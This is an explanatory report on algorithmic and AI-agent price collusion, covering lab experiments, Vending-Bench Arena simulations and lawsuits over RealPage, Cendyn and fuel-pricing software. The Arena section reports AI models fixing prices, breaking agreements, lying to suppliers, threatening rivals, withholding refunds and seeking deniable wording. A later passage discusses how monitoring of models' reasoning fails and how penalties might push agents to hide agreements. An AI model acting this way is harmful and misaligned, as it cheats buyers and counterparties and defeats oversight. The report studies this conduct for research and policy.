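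This looks more like sellers settling early and no longer experimenting than like a cartel that enforces its own prices, so the objection about failing to learn applies to language models too. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stopped changing at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT sellers mostly drifted above the monopoly price, which left buyers worse off than under a cartel and earned the sellers less than they would have made under competition.

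In mixed markets, Gemini set the high price but earned the least, because DeepSeek and Claude priced a few cents below it and took its buyers. DeepSeek earned the most.

### What the sellers can see

Bichler and colleagues traced much of the difference between high and low prices to how each seller's software presents the market to the model. They began with a set-up like that of Fish and colleagues, in which the model sees all past prices, including its competitor's, and sets a new price every round. In Calvano's market, this kept prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the competitor's prices roughly halved the price score (0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price), and so did replacing the full history with a summary. The score fell to 0.13 when the software did both and the model chose a spread of prices only once every 50 rounds.

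The same contrast appeared in Bertrand's market, which resembles trade in standard memory chips more than a shop with competing brands. Two models selling with full histories kept prices high enough that buyers got only 15% of the gains from trade. When the models received only summaries of their own results, buyers got 95%.

Firms will choose the set-up that earns them the most, which may not be the one that keeps prices highest. A language model with summaries earned 71 to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against four common learning programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. If this happens in real markets, the first firms to adopt language models may bring prices down. But a language model lost to a program called coin betting, which works out what every price would have earned. Coin betting stayed just below the language model's high price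 and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds, and both sellers ended at about half the monopoly price. Better software ended the collusion in this case, as the objection about failing to learn predicts.

Hiding prices is also a less reliable remedy when the sellers' set-ups differ. In one run, a seller with full information charged the monopoly price of 0.36 in all of the last 100 rounds. The other seller matched it two thirds of the time and charged one step less in the rest, which gave it 66% of the profit. In another run, the researchers hid the competitor's prices from the second seller. It learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and the market price averaged 0.26, against a competitive price of about 0.11. These are only single runs. They resemble the example of seller A and seller B, because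 one seller's high price lets the other charge nearly as much without any threat.

### Sellers who choose how much to make

Higher prices in these experiments mean lower sales, but the sellers never decide to produce less. Deshpande and Jacobson tested supply restriction directly. Their sellers competed by choosing how much to produce, as in Cournot's model, and also chose how much to invest in lowering their own costs, up to a cap. They saw their own results, the total output and the price, but not the formula behind them.

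In all three runs of each test, GPT-4 learned to produce the competitive output against an opponent that always produced that amount and against one that always made the most profitable reply to the previous round. When two copies of GPT-4 played each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, they restricted supply, as defined in the first section, by cutting output to as little as half the competitive level. Prices averaged between 110% and more than 180% of the competitive price, and sometimes exceeded 200%.

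Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the restriction was deliberate. They show that both sellers would have reached the competitive output within about three rounds if each had made its most profitable reply, but this doesn't show that the models could find that output. They also show that the models nearly always invested the right amount, but this is weak evidence because the right amount was always the maximum allowed. The best evidence that the restriction was deliberate is that GPT-4 found the competitive output against the other kinds of opponent. Some runs may still have cut output further than a cartel would. In the first section's example, a cartel produces three quarters of the competitive output. If two sellers cut to half of it, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900, the same as without any restriction.

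In a market of five sellers with shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, the four largest produced less than the competitive amount and the smallest produced more. Prices averaged 12 to 32% above the competitive level, and the smallest seller more than doubled its profit. Its output was too small to lower the price much. The small memory makers would be in a similar position if the large companies were holding back production.

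### How far the markets resemble real ones

Calvano's market is closest to an online marketplace where a few brands compete and everyone can see their prices. Sellers in it could not offer secret discounts like those of the railways. The output experiment is closer to electricity generation or polysilicon production, but its sellers could double production from one round to the next, and they kept no stocks and built no plants. It is therefore weak evidence on whether software would hold back the building of a new chip factory.

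None of the experiments lets a new seller enter, although a newcomer with the same cost of $1 could earn a good profit at $1.80. The sellers also don't have to pay for a plant. If each seller in Calvano's market had a fixed cost of $25 a round, the competitive profit of $22 would not cover it, and both would need some of the profit that is scored as collusion to stay in business. In heavily automated industries, a price above the competitive benchmark is therefore a weaker sign of harm than it is in these experiments.

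The experiments also leave out the managers who oversee the software. A manager who saw prices stuck at $3.00 and profits at less than half the competitive level would soon change the software, but might be slower to change software that had settled on a high, profitable price.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude, but two tests of this gave conflicting results. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt without saying how to follow it. Two patient sellers that had charged $2.31 without the instruction charged $1.04 with it, below the competitive price of $1.47 and barely above cost. At that price each would earn about $2 a round instead of $22. Few firms would choose to give that instruction, and the paper notes that an authority might not be able to check whether they had.

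*Institutional AI* found that a written ban made almost no difference. In its market two sellers choose how much to make of two goods, and they can collude by each specialising in one good and leaving the other to its competitor. The paper sorted 90 runs with no ban, 90 with a written ban and 90 with enforced rules into levels of collusion:

| | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 71% of runs |
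| Written ban in the prompt | 69% |
| Published rules with automatic penalties | 24% |

Both experiments included GPT-5-mini, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The markets and the wording of the bans differed, and the test with GPT-5-mini alone had only five runs of each combination.

A separate program enforced the rules by watching the quantities for warning signs, such as sellers changing output together or each dominating one good. It could issue a warning, then fine the seller 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. A seller could earn credits for returning to normal competition, and every seller saw a notice of its current status before each decision. Severe collusion, the top level, fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. But the experiment judged collusion by how far the sellers specialised and how concentrated the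 market for each good was, and the same signs triggered the fines. The sellers clearly learned to avoid what the program punished, but this measure cannot show whether buyers paid much less.

Deshpande and Jacobson regulated only the largest sellers. They required the seller with 35% of the market to choose the most profitable reply to the previous round's output, so it could not hold back output to get a higher price later. Prices fell towards the competitive level. When the seller with 25% also had to follow the rule, prices came very close to that level, although language models still ran the other three sellers. To impose this rule, a regulator would have to know demand and each seller's costs well enough to calculate the right output. State electricity commissions have to examine costs in much the same way. The rule also lowers prices only to the Cournot level, which is above cost.

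### Reading the models' reasoning

Language models produce written reasons for their prices, which managers at rival companies rarely do, and a competition authority could ask to read them. Asking the model whether it colludes would reveal little. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 about collusion in October 2024, it answered that it would not help and that such conduct was illegal and unethical.

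Lee and Park tested whether someone could detect collusion in their nine models by reading the models' reasoning. For each model, they compared the influences it wrote about, such as the competitor's last price, with those that statistically predicted its next price. They also compared the attitude it expressed, competitive or cooperative, with the direction its prices moved. If colluding models hid their reasons, the most collusive ones should have shown the largest gaps.

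Across the models, there was no reliable link between collusion and honest reasoning. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, yet it kept them above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, was less accurate about its influences but open about cooperating. Lee and Park conclude that reading the models' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, and that authorities should look at prices. The reasoning still has some use, since a reader could have seen the cooperation in the Claude sellers' text. But checking only whether the stated reasons were honest would have missed GPT-5's high prices.

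Searching the models' notes for suspicious words would work less well. In Lee's markets, collusion came up in DeepSeek's notes for 34% of its decisions, more often than in Gemini's (23%) or Claude's (21%), although markets run entirely by DeepSeek were far more competitive. It came up in GPT's notes for 0.1% of decisions, but buyers in GPT's markets paid the highest prices.

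## AI agents running simulated businesses: agreements made and broken

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, sellers can message one another, unlike the sellers in those experiments. Several language models each run a vending machine at the same site for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices, and send one another e-mails and money, so they can form an explicit cartel. In most of the rounds Andon Labs held in 2026, some of the models formed one.

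### The rules and the goal

The Arena adds competitors to the single-seller test described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by e-mail, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries arrive late, a good supplier may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

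The instructions tell the model to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and state that nothing except the final balance will count. Refunds therefore only lower the score, and successful price agreements only raise it. Discussions of the spring rounds quoted a stronger wording, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", which comes close to inviting misconduct. The results show how models behave when their employer names money as the only goal. They might behave differently if the employer also asked for lawful conduct.

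### February to June

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, competed in a business simulation against three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It persuaded all three to join a price agreement, according to Claude World. Inc. gives the agreed prices as $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When water reached $3, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!", Futurism reports. It also directed its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When one competitor ran short of stock, Claude Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75%.

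Opus 4.7 lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which refunded every customer and quoted real prices when it bargained with suppliers. But GPT-5.5 also took part in price cartels.

Opus 4.8, which followed in May, fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and had dropped their other deceptions, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But it still agreed on prices with competitors and sometimes divided the market with them. In one game it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened sellers who undercut the agreed price. In one e-mail it warned a seller that it and another competitor had far deeper reserves, and that the seller would run out of money first in a price war.

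Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Customers in the Arena almost always buy from the cheapest machine, but Opus 4.8 kept its Coke price well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped, calling this "premium positioning".

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports on five games run in June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted them and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still came last. Early in one game it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, after small price cuts had reduced its profits, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

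Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in its own business simulations outside the Arena. Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of its 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which may explain some of the difference in cartels. But the share of its e-mails that were about coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

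### A floor price in July

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each seller used a human name, and the models were told that the others were also AI models, but not which model used which name. They could complain to "management", which never acted on a complaint and always sent the same automatic reply, saying that it "may or may not" act.

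All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry e-mail but declined to report the price cut, calling it competitive, not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price. Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first. A real company that made this complaint to a competition authority would be admitting that it had joined a cartel, though China's polysilicon producers did ask their regulator to act against sellers who charged too little.

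Over the six games of the round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is more than two breaches a game, but these figures count only breaches, so they do not give a failure rate. At one point Opus 5 noted that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but it later proposed price floors and suggested that the sellers divide the products between them.

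Breaking truces did not win the round. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The $11,182 that some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give as the highest balance was Opus 5's average when it played alone. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over the six games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54.

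### No agreements in September

The September round had four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered price agreements about thirty times and rejected them every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. If the two models were equally prone to collude, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 210. Their opponents also differed, but a model can reject an offer whoever makes it, so the change in Opus 5.5 is probably real.

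Training that removes price fixing evidently need not remove other kinds of deception. All three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it had never paid for.

Comparing the two rounds also gives a rough test of whether the July cartels raised profits. If they did, the July sellers should have earned more than those in the other round, as a share of what they could have earned without competitors.

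| Model | Round | Average balance in the Arena | Average balance alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | about $7,400 | $9,619 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | about $7,000 | $11,182 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10,530 | $14,428 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $8,094 | $9,235 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $7,930 | $10,537 | 75% |

The July sellers ended with no more money than the September sellers, who had no agreements, so there is no sign in these balances that agreeing on prices made sellers richer. The comparison is crude, because a seller's balance also depends on how well it and its competitors bargain and keep their machines stocked.

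### Why promises broke

Talking lets sellers settle on a price, a problem that tacit collusion leaves open. One e-mail from Sol was enough to pick $2.15, but an e-mail doesn't change what each seller gains by cheating.

Suppose 300 people a day buy a drink, all from the cheapest machine. At the agreed price each seller serves 100 and earns $65 a day. By charging $2.14, Sol serves all 300 and earns $192, a gain of $127. Opus 5 noticed within a day, far sooner than cheating could be detected on the railways, where Albert Fink could only count cars. But the response was weak. If both competitors match the $2.14, Sol goes back to 100 customers and earns $64, one dollar a day less than under the agreement, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one. If they had instead sold at cost, $1.50, for two days, Sol would have lost $130 and had no reason to cheat.

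If demand had been strong enough to empty all three machines at $2.15, as Sol's promise implied, nobody could have gained by cutting the price. Buyers gained little from the breach. After Opus 5 matched Sol's price, they paid one cent less than the cartel price and still 43% more than the drinks had cost the sellers.

The rules of the game give further reasons to cheat. The year has a known last day, after which no one can retaliate. In strict theory, the agreement unravels backwards from that day, because a seller who expects everyone to cheat on the last day has nothing to lose by cheating the day before. Sol cheated straight away, though, so the end date probably doesn't explain its cheating. A model's reputation also doesn't follow it from one game to the next, as a company's would.

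How the models understood the goal may matter more. Andon Labs scores each seller on its own balance, but press accounts describe the mission as making more money than the other models. A seller that wants to come first doesn't get ahead through a cartel that enriches all its members equally, but it can by persuading the others to keep their prices up while it undercuts them. Real managers have some of this motive when their pay or share price depends on beating competitors, but they can also be content with a comfortable second place.

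### Selling stock to a competitor

Some of the models found a better way to control a competitor's prices than asking for a promise, which was to control its supplies. TechFeed describes how Opus 5 acted as a wholesaler to the others in July and offered a bulk discount on condition that the buyer followed its retail prices, which lawyers call resale price maintenance. Andon Labs had already seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, use a competitor's dependence on them for supplies to dictate its prices. In June Fable 5 planned the same thing, writing of a "dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

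Suppose that in the example above Opus 5 supplies one competitor with 100 bottles a day at $1.35, when other wholesalers charge $1.50. If the competitor sells them at $2.15, it earns $80 a day instead of $65. If it undercuts by a cent, it earns $79, because Opus 5 still supplies only 100 bottles. Cheating no longer raises its profit, even for a day.

The competitor could buy 200 more bottles elsewhere at $1.50 and sell them at $2.14 for another $128 in profit, about the same gain as Sol's. But the order would take time to arrive, and Opus 5 could meanwhile stop the discount, which is worth $15 a day. Stopping it would punish only that seller. Opus 5 would lose its wholesale profit on that customer but would not have to cut its own retail price, so the threat is easier to believe than a threat of price war. Green and Porter's railways fought general price wars partly because they had no way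 to punish one member alone.

A supplier's hold over a competitor lasts only as long as the competitor lacks a good alternative. It therefore made sense for Opus 4.6 to keep sending competitors to expensive suppliers, since a seller that pays too much elsewhere is more willing to accept conditions, and for Fable 5 to aim for a dependent customer. In the simulation anyone can search for another wholesaler, and a competent buyer such as GPT-6 Sol would probably soon find one. In an automated industry, a company would have a similar hold if it sold to the public and also controlled something its competitors could not easily buy from anyone else. The railways' contracts protected Chicago's grain elevator owners in a similar way, because they determined where the grain went.

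The case for supply leverage rests more on these incentives than on the number of deals that lasted. A conditional discount can also fail if the wholesaler is tempted to cheat. Opus 5 earned a little on every bottle its competitor sold, which gave it some reason to leave that competitor alone, but it broke 11 truces, so it was not a dependable supplier.

### Models that recognise the test

All this happened in a simulation, and the models often notice. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed sellers to message one another and that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices. Anthropic's later model Fable 5.2, playing alone, recalled the paper behind the benchmark and how it models demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). People who lie and make pacts in a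 board game do not necessarily do so at work, and the same may be true of a model that takes the Arena for a game.

Part of the answer is that players of such board games have all agreed to be deceived, whereas no one told these models that deception was allowed. Fable 5's behaviour also does not fit the excuse. It was willing to lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and the insurer was just as imaginary as the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided conduct that is easy to detect, but that would not easily explain why it was willing to fix prices by e-mail, which leaves a written record.

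Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and it speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused because integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that refuses because of the risk may collude in a market where it expects no punishment, so Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are reassuring only if it had other reasons for them.

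Fable 5.2 was so suspicious that it hurt its own business. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

A test in real markets would settle the question, but the first one is too small to help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. By early December, eight of these businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day, had made 11 sales between them and lost about $1,140. The businesses sell different things, so they have no common price to fix.

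### No penalties

Nobody in the Arena enforces competition law. In a real market, an agreement to charge at least $2.15 would break the Sherman Act as soon as the others accepted it, even if everyone cheated the next day, and the e-mails would prove it. The buyers suing the memory-chip makers have no such message, and a company whose software wrote one would have given its opponents the evidence they needed.

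This should make explicit cartels between AI agents rarer in practice than in the Arena, if the companies using the agents read their messages or expect someone else to. Opus 4.8's fear of hidden penalties suggests that the threat of a fine can change what a model does. The enforced rules in *Institutional AI* had the same effect on sellers who could not talk. A plain instruction might also help. TechRepublic cites a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling AI managers not to coerce other agents reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

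Penalties would also give the agents a reason to hide their agreements. Fable 5 was already looking for a harmless name for its proposal in a simulation where it had nothing to fear from management. A model facing real penalties could stop e-mailing competitors and watch their prices instead, which is not an offence in American law. It could also turn to wholesale discounts with conditions attached. American courts have judged minimum resale prices case by case since 2007, so a deal like Opus 5's would be harder to condemn than the $2.15 floor, even though it might keep prices up for longer.

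## Pricing software in real markets: petrol stations, rented flats and casino hotels

Sellers of petrol, rented flats and hotel rooms have used pricing software for years in markets subject to competition law. Outsiders rarely know which sellers use it or what they would charge without it. The best evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit that makes the data public.

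### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Its suppliers say it trains on past prices, costs and sales, adjusts as new results arrive, and mostly runs without human intervention. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured the software's effect on stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

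Stations did not announce that they had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from each station's pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four measures they used: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and the strength of the reaction to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each station, they found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. Because one sharp change could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other.

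About 20% of stations passed this test. That share proves little by itself, because about a quarter of stations would pass by chance if the four changes fell at random over three years. The timing is better evidence, since most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' advertising suggests the software was reaching the market.

A second difficulty is that stations chose whether to buy the software. An owner whose margins were about to rise anyway, perhaps because a competitor was closing, might have been more willing to pay for it. Brand headquarters had helped stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would, regardless of local conditions. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

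Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. Better demand prediction could also raise margins by letting stations charge more at busy times, but it could do so even for a station with no neighbours. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted the software. Where all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% increase is about 3 cents, or 2% of the price, which few drivers would notice.

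In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. They took this as a sign that the programs were learning to collude tacitly. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than the Q-learning sellers in the experiments needed, so the software probably did not learn from scratch. The delay would also fit a simpler explanation, that managers took a year to trust the software and stop overruling it.

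The programs' behaviour supports the first explanation. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Undercutting brings in few extra customers if the neighbour matches the cut within minutes.

The study has limits that better statistics cannot remove. The researchers never saw the software and do not know whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices. A brand that promoted the software might have changed its pricing policy at the same time, though that should have raised margins at isolated stations too. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any supplier or brand, and they urge competition authorities to take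 a census of the software in use.

### RealPage and American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of rent-setting software to American landlords, so competitors in this market certainly share a supplier. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the software worked. Two of RealPage's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords' record-keeping systems. They used this private information to recommend rents to competing landlords. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on figures that each landlord typed in, which could also include competitors' private data.

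Signed leases record discounts that advertised rents leave out. A landlord who advertises a flat at $2,000 a month and gives a new tenant one month free on a one-year lease is charging about $1,833 a month. Albert Fink's railway cartel broke down repeatedly because he could not see discounts of this kind, whereas software that reads the leases can detect them.

The department also objected to what it called the software's "guardrails". It alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents but could recommend one above a ceiling set in the same way. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling $2,200, and a building's own vacancies justify a rent of $1,700 in winter and $2,300 in summer. The software would recommend $1,800 and $2,300, raising the average rent from $2,000 to $2,050.

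Another feature could change the number of flats that a building aimed to let. The settlement forbids RealPage to lower that target artificially, which would restrict supply. Suppose fifty landlords each own 100 flats that rent for $2,000 a month, and every two flats left empty in the city raise all rents by $1. A landlord who leaves two empty loses $4,000 a month and gains $98. If all fifty do it, rents rise by $50, and each landlord still loses $4,000 but gains $4,900. No landlord would do this alone, but all of them profit if a shared program does it for everyone.

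Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. Landlords using it raised rents faster in booms and cut them in slumps, as a well-informed landlord would. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, even in buildings without it. Their model attributed about $25 a month per flat to coordination. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month for each flat priced by such software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on estimates of what landlords would have charged on their own.

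RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says landlords are free to reject its recommendations, and its use of combined, anonymous data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. The finding that users cut rents in slumps gives this some support but does not explain why rents rose at nearby buildings without the software.

### The settlements

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Under the settlement, the software may use only a landlord's own private data and public information to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train the underlying models on other landlords' data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Any limit on price cuts must match the limit on increases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage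 may not reward them for accepting one. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and government officials may inspect the code. The terms last seven years unless the department ends them early.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Critics and landlords' lawyers agree it changes little. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as before.

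This judgement seems too harsh on the settlement, which requires the removal of live data on competitors and a one-sided floor, the features that most resembled a cartel's tools. But landlords in the same city may still follow recommendations from a single model trained on all of their old leases. If that model has learned that renters generally accept increases, it will recommend increases to every landlord.

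Most of the cases against the landlords have also ended in settlements. The Justice Department settled with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar that August, LivCor in December and the Dallas manager Willow Bridge in 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines sensitive information to include any data about a particular property that someone could reasonably use to work out present or future rents, supply or demand. A group of states is still suing RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The District of Columbia has agreed settlements in its own case, including $9.3 million from two landlords (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

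Renters sued separately and settled with 41 companies, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* (2026). A federal court has approved the settlement, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund of $359,925,000 covers people who paid rent on a property licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site. If the White House estimate is right, the fund equals about a tenth of what renters overpaid in 2023 alone. If the lower estimate is closer, it still covers only a small part of what they overpaid over the seven years. Settlements reflect the risk of losing at trial, so the amount is poor evidence of the actual harm.

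### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have heard cases about hotels that used Cendyn's software. Its main product, GuestRev, recommends room rates at least daily and can load them directly into a hotel's booking system. In both cases, the guests who sued alleged that hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations.

Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). They had first claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes and an agreement between them is the rim. The trial judge found no facts suggesting a rim, and the guests dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

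The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel may then charge for a late check-out but still wants to take guests from the others. The judges held that a licence that leaves every hotel free to set its own rates does not restrain competition between hotels. The guests had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges noted that such a claim might have changed the analysis. They did not decide whether a hotel may give a supplier binding control of its prices. In December 2025 the full court declined to rehear the case, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take it.

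On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed guests of Atlantic City casino hotels to continue their lawsuit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The guests claimed that pricing software continuously combined the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures to produce each hotel's rate, and that every hotel knew this. The judges thought that companies rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from such data.

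| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| What the appeals court had to judge | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn | An alleged agreement among the hotels |
| Did the guests allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data? | No | Yes |
| Recommendations accepted, as alleged | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Dismissed | Continues |

The Atlantic City guests also said that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. They also said that in 2022 the hotels let 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. An ordinary hotel might independently choose to fill fewer rooms at higher rates after finding that its old rates were too low. That choice is stranger for a casino hotel, which has traditionally sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers. If a guest would pay $80 for a room and lose $100 at the tables,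 the hotel gives up $180 of revenue by leaving the room empty to protect its room rate. The Third Circuit could think of no explanation except collusion. That is too strong, because gamblers who come only for cheap rooms may gamble little, but the hotels will have to show this.

The guests also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices, and that one of its executives urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The hotels replied that a joint plan was unlikely because they had bought the software over a span of 14 years. The judges answered that the alleged conspiracy was about how the hotels used the software from 2018, when all of them had it. They also held that hotels could fix prices even if they sometimes departed from those prices.

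Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's ruling as a break with the Ninth Circuit's. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the ruling could bring the question before the Supreme Court. The two rulings seem easier to reconcile than this suggests. The Ninth Circuit said that hotels which agreed to follow a third party's prices would undoubtedly break the law, but the claim before it alleged neither an agreement nor pooled data. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also identifies data pooling as a significant difference.

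Nobody has yet established in court how the software works. Both cases concern the same products, but only one set of guests alleged that the software pooled hotels' data, and both courts ruled on allegations alone. If evidence shows that Cendyn kept each hotel's data separate, the Atlantic City case will be much weaker. The Justice Department's advice to companies is close to the Third Circuit's reasoning. According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, told companies in September 2026 to "know what data go in" and where the results go.

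### Californian petrol and the new state laws

In June 2026 Californian drivers sued operators of more than 1,700 filling stations, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports their claim that software from Kalibrate Fuel Systems adjusted prices automatically using the operators' shared confidential data. The drivers say this added as much as 22 cents a gallon to petrol and 33 cents to diesel. They estimate that each extra cent costs Californians $134 million a year. On these figures, the total for petrol would be less than $3 billion a year, because 22 cents is the highest increase alleged and many stations belong to other companies.

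This suit depends on the confidential data and on AB 325, a state law that took effect in January 2026. Published prices alone could not support it, though they might have supported a suit over the German stations' software. AB 325 makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce anyone into adopting the price it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices.

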